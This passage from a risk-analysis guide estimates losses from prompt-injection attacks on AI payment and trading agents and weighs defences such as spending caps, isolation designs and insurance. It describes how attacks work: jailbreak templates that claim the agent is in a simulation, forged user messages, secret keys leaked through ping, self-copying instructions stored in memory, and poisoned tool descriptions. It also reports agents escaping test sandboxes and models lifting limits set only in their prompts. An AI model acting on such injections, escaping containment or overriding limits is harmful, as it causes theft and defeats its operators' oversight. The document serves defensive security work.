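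Now suppose the only danger is a single working attack, which appears in 2% of years and empties half the accounts. The average annual loss is still $50,000 (2% × 500 × $5,000), but the 99th-percentile loss is $2.5 million. Each customer still has a 1% chance a year of losing $5,000. A single event that causes many losses is called a common shock.

| Pattern of losses (invented) | Expected annual loss | 99% loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
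|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% per account | $50,000 | $90,000 | $96,000 |
| 2% chance that half the accounts lose | $50,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Independent, 0.5% per account, plus a 0.5% chance that all accounts lose | $50,000 | $60,000 | $2.5 million |

The last row has the lowest 99% loss but the largest possible disaster, $5 million. The disaster happens less than once in a hundred years, so the 99% loss does not reflect it. A provider should use expected shortfall or look at the cost of the shock directly.

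Having many accounts doesn't help a provider learn how likely a common shock is. If 1,000 accounts go two years without a loss, the provider has 2,000 agent-years of data, and the 3/*T* bound for independent losses is 0.0015 loss events per agent-year. For a common shock, only the two calendar years count, so the bound is 1.5 shocks a year. If the yearly chance of a shock is 2% and nothing else causes losses, the provider has a 90% chance of going five years without a loss.

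### Why more accounts don't dilute the risk

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the risk that remains however many agents there are. They use it for trading decisions, but it applies equally to losses. If *N* accounts each have a loss with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two accounts' losses is *ρ*, then:

Variance of the average loss per account = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

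Only the first term shrinks as the provider adds accounts. In the example where half the accounts lose together, *ρ* is about 0.49, but a much smaller correlation still matters. At *ρ* = 0.01, the standard deviation of the total loss for 1,000 accounts is 3.3 times what it would be with independent losses. For 100,000 accounts, the ratio is about 32. A growing provider therefore can't rely on its size to smooth out its losses unless it has good reason to think that *ρ* is almost zero.

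### How far a working attack carries

The best public evidence comes from the Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and reran them on the competition's 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. This share also depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally succeeded against.

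| Model the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on other models too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A backup agent from another developer therefore gives a firm good protection against crude attacks but little against the best ones.

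Some attacks also worked across tasks. The 63 nearly identical texts based on the claim that the agent was in a simulation succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participant changed a few words between versions, and one success was enough for a scenario to count, so 21 of 41 is not the success rate of any single text. The template with the next widest reach worked in eight scenarios and on five models.

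These rates may overstate how easily attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Some attacks had therefore probably been developed against several models. Zou reports transfer rates of 15% to 50% in the earlier contest. For most models, rates of 50% or less don't support Zou's conclusion that an injection that works in the wild probably affects other deployments too.

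Many attacks don't transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed-source model. This helps a customer who can choose among models, but it does little for a provider whose accounts all run the same one. That provider has to rely on differences between its customers' tasks for protection. The most effective attack strategies mostly differed between tool-calling, coding and screen-operating agents, so 1,000 agents that all pay invoices are probably more exposed to a single attack than 1,000 agents with unrelated jobs.

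### Agents that make the same trade

Trading agents can fail together because one false report may lead them all to sell, even if none of them follows a hidden instruction. In 2013, a false tweet from a hijacked Associated Press account wiped $136 billion off the stock market within minutes, as automated systems traded on it.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which agents traded the way three models had in tests. When 100 agents followed the DeepSeek model's decisions, one fake headline about an investigation caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs. With 400 agents, it caused a crash in every run, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings on average.

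Mixing the three models made no difference to this attack. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 92% of runs whether they all followed DeepSeek or a mixture, since all three models tended to sell on the headline. Timing mattered much more. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, instead of every four minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Mixing models would have helped against the Associated Press tweet, since one of the three nearly always held its position after reading it.

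Ross and colleagues also doubt that using a variety of models is enough. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of more capable models, and sharing a developer had no clear effect. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model.

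In one set of simulated markets, every agent read eight comments claiming that a stock's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When models made all the trades, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. When the comments were neutral, the models priced the stock more accurately than the random traders did.

The link with capability is less certain than the danger of shared misinformation. All 21 pairs come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons. The experiment also measured trading decisions, not whether models obeyed planted instructions. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers hijacked the more capable Claude models less often than the weaker ones. A better model may therefore reduce the number of successful attacks while making the remaining mistakes more likely to affect many accounts at once.

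### Instructions that stay and spread

An attacker doesn't always have to reach every account separately. If an agent saves an injected instruction in its memory or settings, it may load that instruction whenever it starts and pass it to other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an isolated network running OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The study counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the instruction, acted on it after a restart and passed it on.

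The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the model. It worked best through a shared plug-in, at 82%, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of several messages, and the rates on the first attempt were 22% to 62%. None of the planted instructions moved money, but one made the agent fetch further instructions from the attacker, which could include making payments.

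In all 90 further trials, the saved instruction was still there after five restarts. Deleting the original message therefore doesn't end such an attack. Some agents blocked the harmful command but still passed on the instruction, so a provider can't assume that an account with no losses is free of it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of Morris II, a self-copying email attack, on messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant. The tests showed that such an attack was feasible, but they did not involve an outbreak on public email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) claims automated spread between different agent platforms through saved files. Such spread would make using a mixture of platforms a weaker defence. Wang and Saxena also cite an experiment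 in which text planted in a cryptocurrency agent's memory triggered unauthorised transfers.

The 14 Bankr wallets may be a real case of one weakness affecting several accounts, but stolen keys could also explain that theft.

Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on a simple product, which Wang and Saxena take from the study of epidemics:

New infections per infected agent = agents that read each message × chance that a reader follows it and passes it on

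The infection can keep growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. At a 10.7% success rate, which one benchmark measured for Claude Opus 4.6, ten readers per message are enough. At the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, it would take more than 200. Both rates count agents that followed an instruction, whether or not they would have passed it on, so the number of readers needed is probably higher. If a provider's agents never read each other's messages or share memory, an infection can't spread this way, although a poisoned plug-in could still reach all of them.

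Zhang and colleagues projected the spread among 40,000 agents that each meet five others per round. Even if owners cleaned half the infected agents every round, 37% to 58% of all agents would stay infected. They conclude that clean-up alone can't prevent a large outbreak. But in their epidemic model, the infection dies out if owners clean more than 67% of infected agents per round for the most resistant AI model, or 81% for the least resistant. Thousands of separate OpenClaw owners are unlikely to clean that many, but a provider that can reset every agent's memory at once might.

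### Blocking an attack everywhere

Central control also lets a provider protect every customer with one change. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested a defence that shifts a model's internal activations by a fixed amount whenever it reads text from a tool, to make the model less likely to treat that text as instructions. He replayed 2,052 attacks based on texts that had succeeded in an earlier contest, and none worked.

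With the defence in place, an attacker who revised the attacks still succeeded about 18% of the time on the two models Russinovich tested most thoroughly, down from about 70% without it. The defence was weaker against attacks that change one detail of a legitimate action, such as putting a false account number on a genuine invoice, and stopped only 13 of 18. Russinovich was testing his own defence, on models whose internals are public, so the results need independent confirmation.

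The gap between zero and 18% matters for a loss estimate because blocking a known attack can end the current shock quickly but does much less to reduce the chance of the next one. A provider should therefore assume that a fast block mainly shortens a shock, and lower its estimate of the yearly chance of a shock only if tests with revised attacks support it.

### Adding a common shock to the simulation

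The earlier simulation can include common shocks as a second source of loss in each year:

```
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    total  = ordinary losses from all accounts, drawn as before
    shocks = random Poisson number with average shock_rate
    repeat shocks times:
        share  = random share of accounts the attack works on
        hours  = random time until payments stop
        hit    = smaller of (accounts * share)
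                 and (accounts_per_hour * hours)
        stolen = hit * average_loss_per_account
        total  = total + smaller of stolen and outflow_limit
    save total
```

Here `outflow_limit` is the most money that can leave all accounts combined before payments stop. The program has to draw the share and the time once per shock. If it drew them separately for each account, the differences would average out and the program would understate the largest shocks. The provider should also remove shared attacks from the ordinary loss rate, or it will count them twice.

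The transfer tests are only a rough guide to the share. For accounts with the same model and very similar tasks, 50% is a reasonable central value, because at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when repeated. The provider can improve on this estimate by running its own successful test attacks on copies of many customers' set-ups and counting how many fail to the same attack.

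The yearly chance of a shock is much harder to estimate. If the provider has no better evidence, it should show results for several probabilities, such as 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and ask whether it could survive the shock.

### What limits the size of a shock

Suppose the attack in the example empties 50 accounts an hour (an invented rate), stealing $250,000 an hour. If the yearly chance of a shock is 2% and there are no other losses, the 99th-percentile yearly loss equals the cost of one shock.

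| Time until payments stop | Accounts emptied | Cost of one shock | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 10 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 hours | 100 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 hours or more | 500 | $2.5 million | $50,000 |

An attack lasts until the last payment stops, so its duration includes the time to notice the theft, find someone with the authority to act and shut the agents down. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. Wang and Saxena report that an update reactivated old code on one server, that this code sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and that nothing outside the trading software stopped it.

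Even fast detection doesn't help if the money leaves first. If all 1,000 agents process their invoices at nine o'clock and pay by instant transfer, the attack may be over within a minute. Spreading the work over the day would slow the theft and give the provider time to react, much as staggered decisions did in the simulated market.

A limit on total daily outflow caps each day's losses even if nobody notices the attack. If the bank lets no more than $400,000 a day leave all the accounts combined, for example, a thief can take at most that much in a day, or $800,000 if the attack continues past midnight. Limits on individual accounts don't have this effect, because 500 thefts of $5,000 from different accounts can each stay within that account's limit. But genuine payments count toward the same total, so an attack could leave real suppliers unpaid.

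A stop switch has to work without the model's approval. In Wang and Saxena's market, an automatic freeze on new orders reduced the average deepest price fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The trading pause that US exchanges use never started in 300 such runs, because the price fell too gradually to trigger it. Under a rule that sold each agent's shares after a 3% loss, forced sales set off further sales in 400 of 450 shocks, until the price had fallen by more than half. For trading agents, the switch should therefore freeze activity rather than sell everything.

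### When an update changes every account

When a provider replaces its model, the risk to all its accounts changes at once. Of the attacks in the Gray Swan transfer test, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The real improvement may be smaller, since the set included attacks developed against the older model but none against the newer one. Switching back to the older model during an outage would still make the provider's accounts much more vulnerable to these attacks.

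The simulation should draw one new success rate for all accounts after each update. Suppose each account's chance of a loss is 0.5% in half of all years and 1.5% in the other half, depending on the model (invented figures). If losses are otherwise independent, the expected annual loss is still $50,000, and the 99th-percentile loss rises only from $90,000 to $115,000. An update that lets one attack work everywhere is far more dangerous, because it raises the chance of the $2.5 million shock.

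The provider can limit that danger by giving the update to 50 accounts first. An attack that emptied all of them would cost $250,000. A week without incident in those accounts doesn't show that the update is safe, because attackers may not have noticed the update yet. The provider should therefore also rerun its known attacks, and revised versions of them, before it updates the other 950 accounts.

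## Choosing limits, checks and insurance by the loss they remove

A single firm has more controls to choose from than a provider trying to stop an attack on a thousand accounts. The firm can compare them by which factor in the loss calculation each one changes.

Each row of the table changes one factor in the manufacturer's worse case, which has a 20% chance of a breach per campaign and an expected 0.4 loss events a year. The breach chances for a single attempt (3.1%) and for the more resistant model (2%) come from the Gray Swan benchmark, and the other changes are invented.

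| Factor | Change | Expected annual loss | 99.9% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $59,000 | $5.5 million |
| Attempts read | Half of all campaigns never reach the agent | $30,000 | $3.5 million |
| Attempts before lock-out | One instead of 15 | $9,200 | $1.5 million |
| Success per attempt | A model with a 2% breach chance | $5,900 | $1.0 million |
| Harmful actions let through | 10% instead of 50% | $11,800 | $1.8 million |
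| Recovery | Half the money from every loss event | $30,000 | $2.8 million |
| Size of a loss | A $50,000 cap on each loss event | $10,100 | At most $150,000 |

The more resistant model gives the lowest average loss, but one year in a thousand still costs more than $1.0 million because the model makes thefts less frequent without reducing their size. The loss cap gives a slightly higher average loss but a far smaller loss in the worst year.

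### Fewer attempts and fewer second chances

The manufacturer can reduce the number of poisoned invoices its agent reads by accepting invoices only through a supplier portal or from addresses on file. New suppliers then have to wait for a clerk to register them. This control fails when a thief takes over a genuine supplier's mailbox.

If the manufacturer blocked every attacker after one failed attempt, its expected annual loss would fall to $9,200, most of the reduction it would get from switching models. The real benefit would be smaller, because some failed attempts go unnoticed and some attackers return under another name. Each false alarm would also delay a genuine supplier's payment.

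### Training and filters

Training the model to resist injections requires no work from the deployer. One common method teaches the model to prioritize trusted instructions over other text. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this method reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and that researchers tested it mainly on models without tools.

Training an agent against prompt injection can also make it worse at a related task. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email assistant requests that the user had not authorised it to answer, some of which falsely claimed that it had permission to reply. The ordinary model replied to 54.0% of those with the false claim, and a version trained against prompt injection replied to 88.2%. In a second test, both versions ignored 4,300 cruder injections, but the trained version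 reported only 54.6% of them to the user, while the ordinary one reported 89.8%. A firm that relies on such reports to lock attackers out would lose many of its warnings.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 defences, including several filters that scan incoming text, with its own system. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel and banking tasks, and on DTap, a benchmark that covers 14 kinds of work with attacks written by an automated red-teamer. The researchers chose models weak enough for attacks to succeed often, so the differences between defences matter more than the absolute rates.

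| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: normal tasks completed | DTap: attacks that succeed | DTap: normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 86.0% | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter) | 36.1% | 85.4% | 38.1% | 80.0% |
| PI Detector (filter) | 9.0% | 50.5% | 26.3% | 56.3% |
| Tool Filter (fewer tools) | 3.4% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL (isolates untrusted text) | 0.2% | 42.5% | 28.4% | 68.7% |
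| RATION (limits on actions) | 0.0% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 80.4% |

A filter can cost more in lost work than it saves by preventing thefts. On AgentDojo, PI Detector reduced the number of normal tasks the agent completed by about 41%. If the manufacturer's savings of $150,000 a year fell by the same share, it would give up about $62,000 a year, more than its entire expected annual loss of $59,000. Such a filter could be worthwhile only for reducing rare, very large losses.

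Filters also miss attacks that contain no suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed authority, for example by saying that company policy had already approved the reply. Two widely used filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter that sees only the email can't know what the user has authorised, and a thief who writes "as agreed with your finance director" can exploit this.

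### Stopping the harmful action

A second model, called a classifier, can check each action before it happens. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, then built attacks to find its weak points. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Payments would be harder to check in one respect, because a $4 million transfer to a firm's largest supplier looks normal even when the account number belongs to a thief, whereas publishing the firm's source code looks wrong whoever asked for it.

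A list of approved payees deals with that case if it contains account numbers as well as names. It causes little inconvenience when a firm pays the same suppliers every month, but a lot when an agent shops at new websites every day. The list fails if the agent can edit it, and it doesn't prevent an inflated payment to a genuine supplier, though that money is easier to get back.

Delays give people time to notice a theft while the money is still in the account. The manufacturer could hold the first payment to any new or changed account for three days. But a supplier whose payments have been diverted may not complain for two months, so a hold without a check only postpones the loss. The manufacturer should use the three days to call the supplier on the phone number it had on file before the change. This slows the first payment and sometimes means missing an early-payment discount.

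### What people catch when they approve

Having a person approve each payment, as many firms would prefer, works badly when requests are frequent. People stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic measured the effect before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and published the results in its announcement of the change. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A research company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

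If managers at the manufacturer caught 13.6% of fraudulent payments, the expected annual loss would fall only from $59,000 to $51,000. Managers might catch more, because the testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic also commissioned the study to support a product that replaces human approval. Still, neither point easily explains the decline within sessions.

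Smaller studies suggest that better on-screen information won't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Those who missed defects were often highly confident, and many ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. Experience may make the problem worse, since software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew.

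People do push back when a request is rare and substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but the gap suggests that people read plans. The manufacturer should therefore ask for approval seldom. With the invoice records assumed earlier, a $10,000 threshold sends a manager 100 payments a year, about two a week. The manufacturer should also require evidence from outside the agent, such as a clerk's phone call to the supplier about a changed account number, because a manager who reads only the agent's summary may be reading the thief's version.

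### A cap on each loss event

With a $50,000 cap, the average loss event costs about $25,300 instead of $148,000, so 0.4 events a year cost $10,100. The tail follows from counting events. A year can cost more than $100,000 only if it has at least three loss events, and more than $150,000 only if it has at least four. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each:

P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) = 0.79%

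P(four or more) = 1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2 + 0.4³/6) = 0.08%

The first chance is below 1%, so the 99% loss is at most $100,000. The second is below 0.1%, so the 99.9% loss is at most $150,000. By the same reasoning, the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years is at most about $144,000, down from $3.1 million.

These bounds don't depend on the spread of the costs, which is the input the manufacturer is least able to test. Even if large thefts were far more common than assumed, the 99.9% loss would be at most $150,000. The bounds still assume that the estimated frequency is right and that loss events are independent.

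A higher cap interferes less with normal business but protects less. With a $200,000 cap, the expected annual loss roughly doubles to $21,700, and the bound on the 99.9% loss quadruples to $600,000.

### What the cap has to count

A thief can get around a limit on each payment by splitting the theft into smaller payments. Despite the manufacturer's $10,000 approval limit, a thief could take $2 million this way. To cap the loss, a limit has to apply to the running total across all payments and tools. Otherwise, a thief who reaches the limit on invoices can continue with refunds.

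The limit's period matters as much as its amount. If the total resets every day, a $50,000 limit allows $250,000 in five working days. The manufacturer can treat $50,000 as the most a loss event can cost only if the total does not reset until somebody has checked where the money went.

A firm that pays one supplier $4 million a month can't cap all its payments at $50,000, but it can cap the total sent to any unconfirmed account. After a supplier's bank details change, the payment software would release at most $50,000 to the new account until a clerk had telephoned the supplier to confirm it. In the manufacturer's worst scenario, this reduces the amount diverted from $8 million to $50,000.

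Du and colleagues measured how much running totals add to rules about single actions. Their system takes limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum for each transfer or a maximum number of emails. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, rules about single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding running totals cut it to 9.1%. On the telecoms tasks in DTap, the totals lowered the rate only from 17.2% to 14.7%, presumably because fewer of those attacks relied on repetition.

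The cap also has to be enforced outside the model, because models have lifted or ignored limits that existed only in their instructions. An ordinary program should add each payment request to the running total and refuse any that would exceed the cap, whatever reason the agent gives. The system that Du and colleagues built blocks any action that breaks a limit the user stated, but when an agent only makes more tool calls than usual, it prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. That is sensible for a count of tool calls, but a spending limit that rose by half after each warning would pass ten times its starting value after six warnings.

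A single unguarded route can defeat the whole set of limits and checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes how this happened to Claude Code. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable, without asking. A hidden instruction made the agent put secret keys into the address it was pinging, and the attacker read them from the resulting network requests. For a payment agent, the equivalent would be a gift-card purchase or a customer credit that nobody thought of as a payment.

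### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs prevent hidden instructions from choosing the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a name or an amount. Ordinary software runs the plan, labels each piece of information with its source, and checks the labels against rules before every tool call.

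Suppose the manufacturer's clerk asks the agent to pay all invoices that match a purchase order. The first model writes the steps: extract the order number, look up the order, compare the amounts and pay the account on file. A hidden instruction in an invoice can make the second model return a false order number or amount. But the instruction can't add a step that changes the supplier's bank details, because the first model finished the plan before either model opened the invoice.

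False values can still do damage, so the rules matter as much as the separation. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. Applied literally, it would stop an agent from paying any invoice, because invoices are untrusted text. The manufacturer can keep the rule by taking the account number from its supplier file and the amount from its purchase order, and using the invoice only to find the right order. A firm without purchase orders has no trusted source for the amount, so it would need a person to check the amount or a cap to limit it.

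Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL tests its rules one tool call at a time, so it may not catch a missing approval until the last step. Their software converts the plan into a map of everything it could do and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as a payment without an earlier approval. If it finds one, the first model gets the path as feedback and rewrites the plan. The method treats a loop as repeating any number of times, which keeps the search finite but may cause it to reject some safe plans. CaMeL must still check rules about actual values while the plan runs, so the method can't replace a running total.

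The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Du and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completed tasks on AgentDojo from 86.0% to 42.5%. CaMeL is a rival to their own system, but *SPA* (2026), which evaluates a related design, reports a similar drop. Four attacks, all in banking tasks, succeeded without that design's rules on untrusted data. None of 949 attacks succeeded once the rules were applied, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The software rejected many legitimate plans because they passed untrusted text to a sensitive tool.

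These losses should be smaller for predictable work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that work through a screen and found that a plan written in advance can often succeed. Such plans worked least well when the right next step depended on what the agent found along the way. Paying invoices against purchase orders therefore suits the design much better than researching an unfamiliar supplier does.

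Isolation can also fail against attacks outside its assumptions. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but 28.4% of attacks on DTap succeeded against it. This may be partly because some of the DTap attacks alter the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the planning model receives as trusted input. Du and colleagues traced most successful adaptive attacks on their own system to altered descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 15.7% to 1.2%. A deployer who adds tools from other companies should therefore lock the tool descriptions in advance and review any change.

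### Better models or less trust in them

Developers and security researchers disagree about how many of these controls will remain necessary. Those who would rely on the model point to rapid progress. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes three defenses for Claude Opus 4.5: training on simulated attacks, classifiers that scan everything the model reads, and experts who keep looking for new attacks. An attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded about 1% of the time, which Anthropic still called a meaningful risk. In the later test by Trajectory Labs, attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without added safeguards, and never with auto mode. If each generation improves this much, agents may soon follow hidden instructions so rarely that they need few other controls.

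*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that a deployer should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce every important limit outside it. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist manipulated pictures, and attackers kept defeating them. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside language models too. It also argues that if the software enforces its rules correctly, tightening a rule never permits something the old rule blocked, whereas retraining a model can weaken it in unexpected places.

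Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that part of the problem remains however intelligent the model is, because the agent sometimes lacks the information that separates genuine messages from false ones. Suppose a supplier writes that its bank details have changed, and a thief sends a message that looks the same in every respect the agent can check. The agent must treat the two alike, so if it accepts 95% of the genuine messages, it also accepts 95% of the false ones. It can cut that to 5% only by rejecting 95% of the genuine ones.

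Their experiments suggest that attackers can create such cases easily. An automated attacker repeatedly rewrote emails to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails, and its first email was enough in 61.4%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the email thread. But the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, and the harm was only a reply, so the 96.7% is weak evidence of how often a payment agent would send money.

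Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases always exist, since whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. In payments, a phone call to the supplier provides the missing information. The proof is therefore a good reason to build verification into the payment process, but only weak evidence that payment agents can never be safe.

Controls outside the model have failed as well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the internet through a shared service for downloading software. The paper attributes the escape to a badly built barrier rather than to the idea of a barrier. That is a fair reading, but a deployer can't assume its own barrier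 is well built until somebody has tried to get past it.

For the manufacturer, a better model cuts the average loss most, and the cap cuts the tail loss most. The cap also limits losses if the estimated breach chance is too low. If a new attack raised that chance to 100%, the manufacturer would expect two loss events a year. Together, they would cost about $50,000 a year on average with the cap and almost $300,000 without it. The capped figure is less than the uncapped agent loses at a 20% breach chance. Because a new attack can raise the breach chance overnight, the manufacturer should adopt the cap before the better model.

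### When to deploy, restrict or refuse

Two tests can turn these figures into a decision. The first weighs the agent's benefit against the average loss and a charge for the tail:

Net benefit = savings − cost of controls − expected annual loss − *r* × expected shortfall

The last term is the yearly cost of being ready for a very bad year, for instance by holding reserves or keeping a credit line open. The rate *r* is the yearly cost per dollar of those reserves or credit. The table uses invented figures of 10% for *r*, $150,000 for savings, and $20,000 a year for running the cap, mainly for telephone calls to suppliers.

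| Set-up | Expected annual loss | Tail charge | Cost of the cap | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% breach chance, no cap | $59,000 | $310,000 | $0 | −$219,000 |
| 2% breach chance, no cap | $6,000 | $54,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| 20% breach chance, $50,000 cap | $10,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 | $106,000 |
| 2% breach chance, $50,000 cap | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $124,000 |

The first set-up saves more than it loses on average, but it fails once the rate for tail losses exceeds about 3%. A manager who looked only at averages would still approve it.

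The second test is whether the firm would survive a very bad year. Suppose the manufacturer could survive a loss of up to $500,000. Both capped set-ups pass this test. The 2% set-up without a cap fails it, despite passing the first, because its 99.9% loss is $1.0 million.

The manufacturer should deploy the agent as planned if it passes both tests at the higher breach chance. It should use the lower chance only if tests of its own workflow support it. If the agent passes only with a cap or with fewer powers, the manufacturer should restrict it. For example, the agent could prepare payments and a clerk could release them, though this would lose some of the savings. If no restricted version passes, or if the manufacturer can't enforce the cap outside the model, it should not deploy the agent.

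Restrictions can be temporary. A firm might start with a $10,000 cap, count the attacks it detects and the genuine payments it delays, and raise the cap once it has better estimates. It should then count both again, since a larger cap also makes the agent a more attractive target.

### What insurance covers

A firm can insure part of the remaining loss. Stolen money usually falls under a crime policy, which may cover computer fraud, false orders sent to the bank, and social engineering, in which a criminal tricks an employee into paying. Theft through a hijacked agent doesn't clearly fit any of these, because nobody broke into the firm's computers, the bank received a genuine order, and the criminal tricked software rather than an employee.

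American courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers payments that people were tricked into making. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that American Tooling Center's policy covered about $834,000 that the manufacturer had sent to a thief after receiving emails from a false supplier. Two years earlier, another appeals court had rejected a similar claim by the oil company Apache, reasoning that the fraudulent email was only incidental to payments the company had made itself. How a court would classify an AI agent's payment is uncertain, so a company using an agent should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that such payments are covered.

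Many insurers now explicitly cover social engineering, but with a much lower limit than for other losses. Suppose the manufacturer's policy pays up to $250,000 per theft above a $25,000 deductible (invented figures). With the 20% chance of a breach and no loss cap, the policy would pay about $19,000 of the $59,000 expected annual loss. After a $1 million theft, the manufacturer would still bear $750,000. Such a policy can't replace the loss cap, because it covers medium-sized thefts but leaves the firm with most of the loss from the largest ones.

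Cyber policies mainly pay for investigating an attack, restoring systems, notifying people whose data leaked and defending lawsuits. Some also cover stolen funds, often with a low limit. Cyber policies are most useful for attacks that leak data without moving any money.

Since January 2026, US insurers have had optional standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. This matters little for theft, because general liability covers injuries and property damage but seldom stolen money. Broader AI exclusions in professional liability policies matter more to companies that supply agents to others. A deployer should check every policy for the words "artificial intelligence" and for conditions such as a required phone call before any change of bank details. If the agent skips that call, the insurer may refuse to pay.

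### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes building insurance into each transaction. Its Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for who holds the money, who approves its release and who pays if the job fails. Some of the researchers work for companies that build payment systems for agents.

In their example, a user named Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's fee goes into escrow, and the agent's provider receives it only after an evaluator confirms the result. The $10 needs more protection because Andy has to hand it over before anyone can check the outcome. An underwriter, which takes on the risk for a price, asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the agreement covers, the provider can lose the collateral, and the underwriter reimburses Andy up to the agreed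 limit. If Andy doesn't pay the premium, he can go ahead only by accepting the whole risk.

The premium in their simulation starts from the expected loss:

Premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for the underwriter's costs, profit and reserves, much like the tail charge in the deployment rule.

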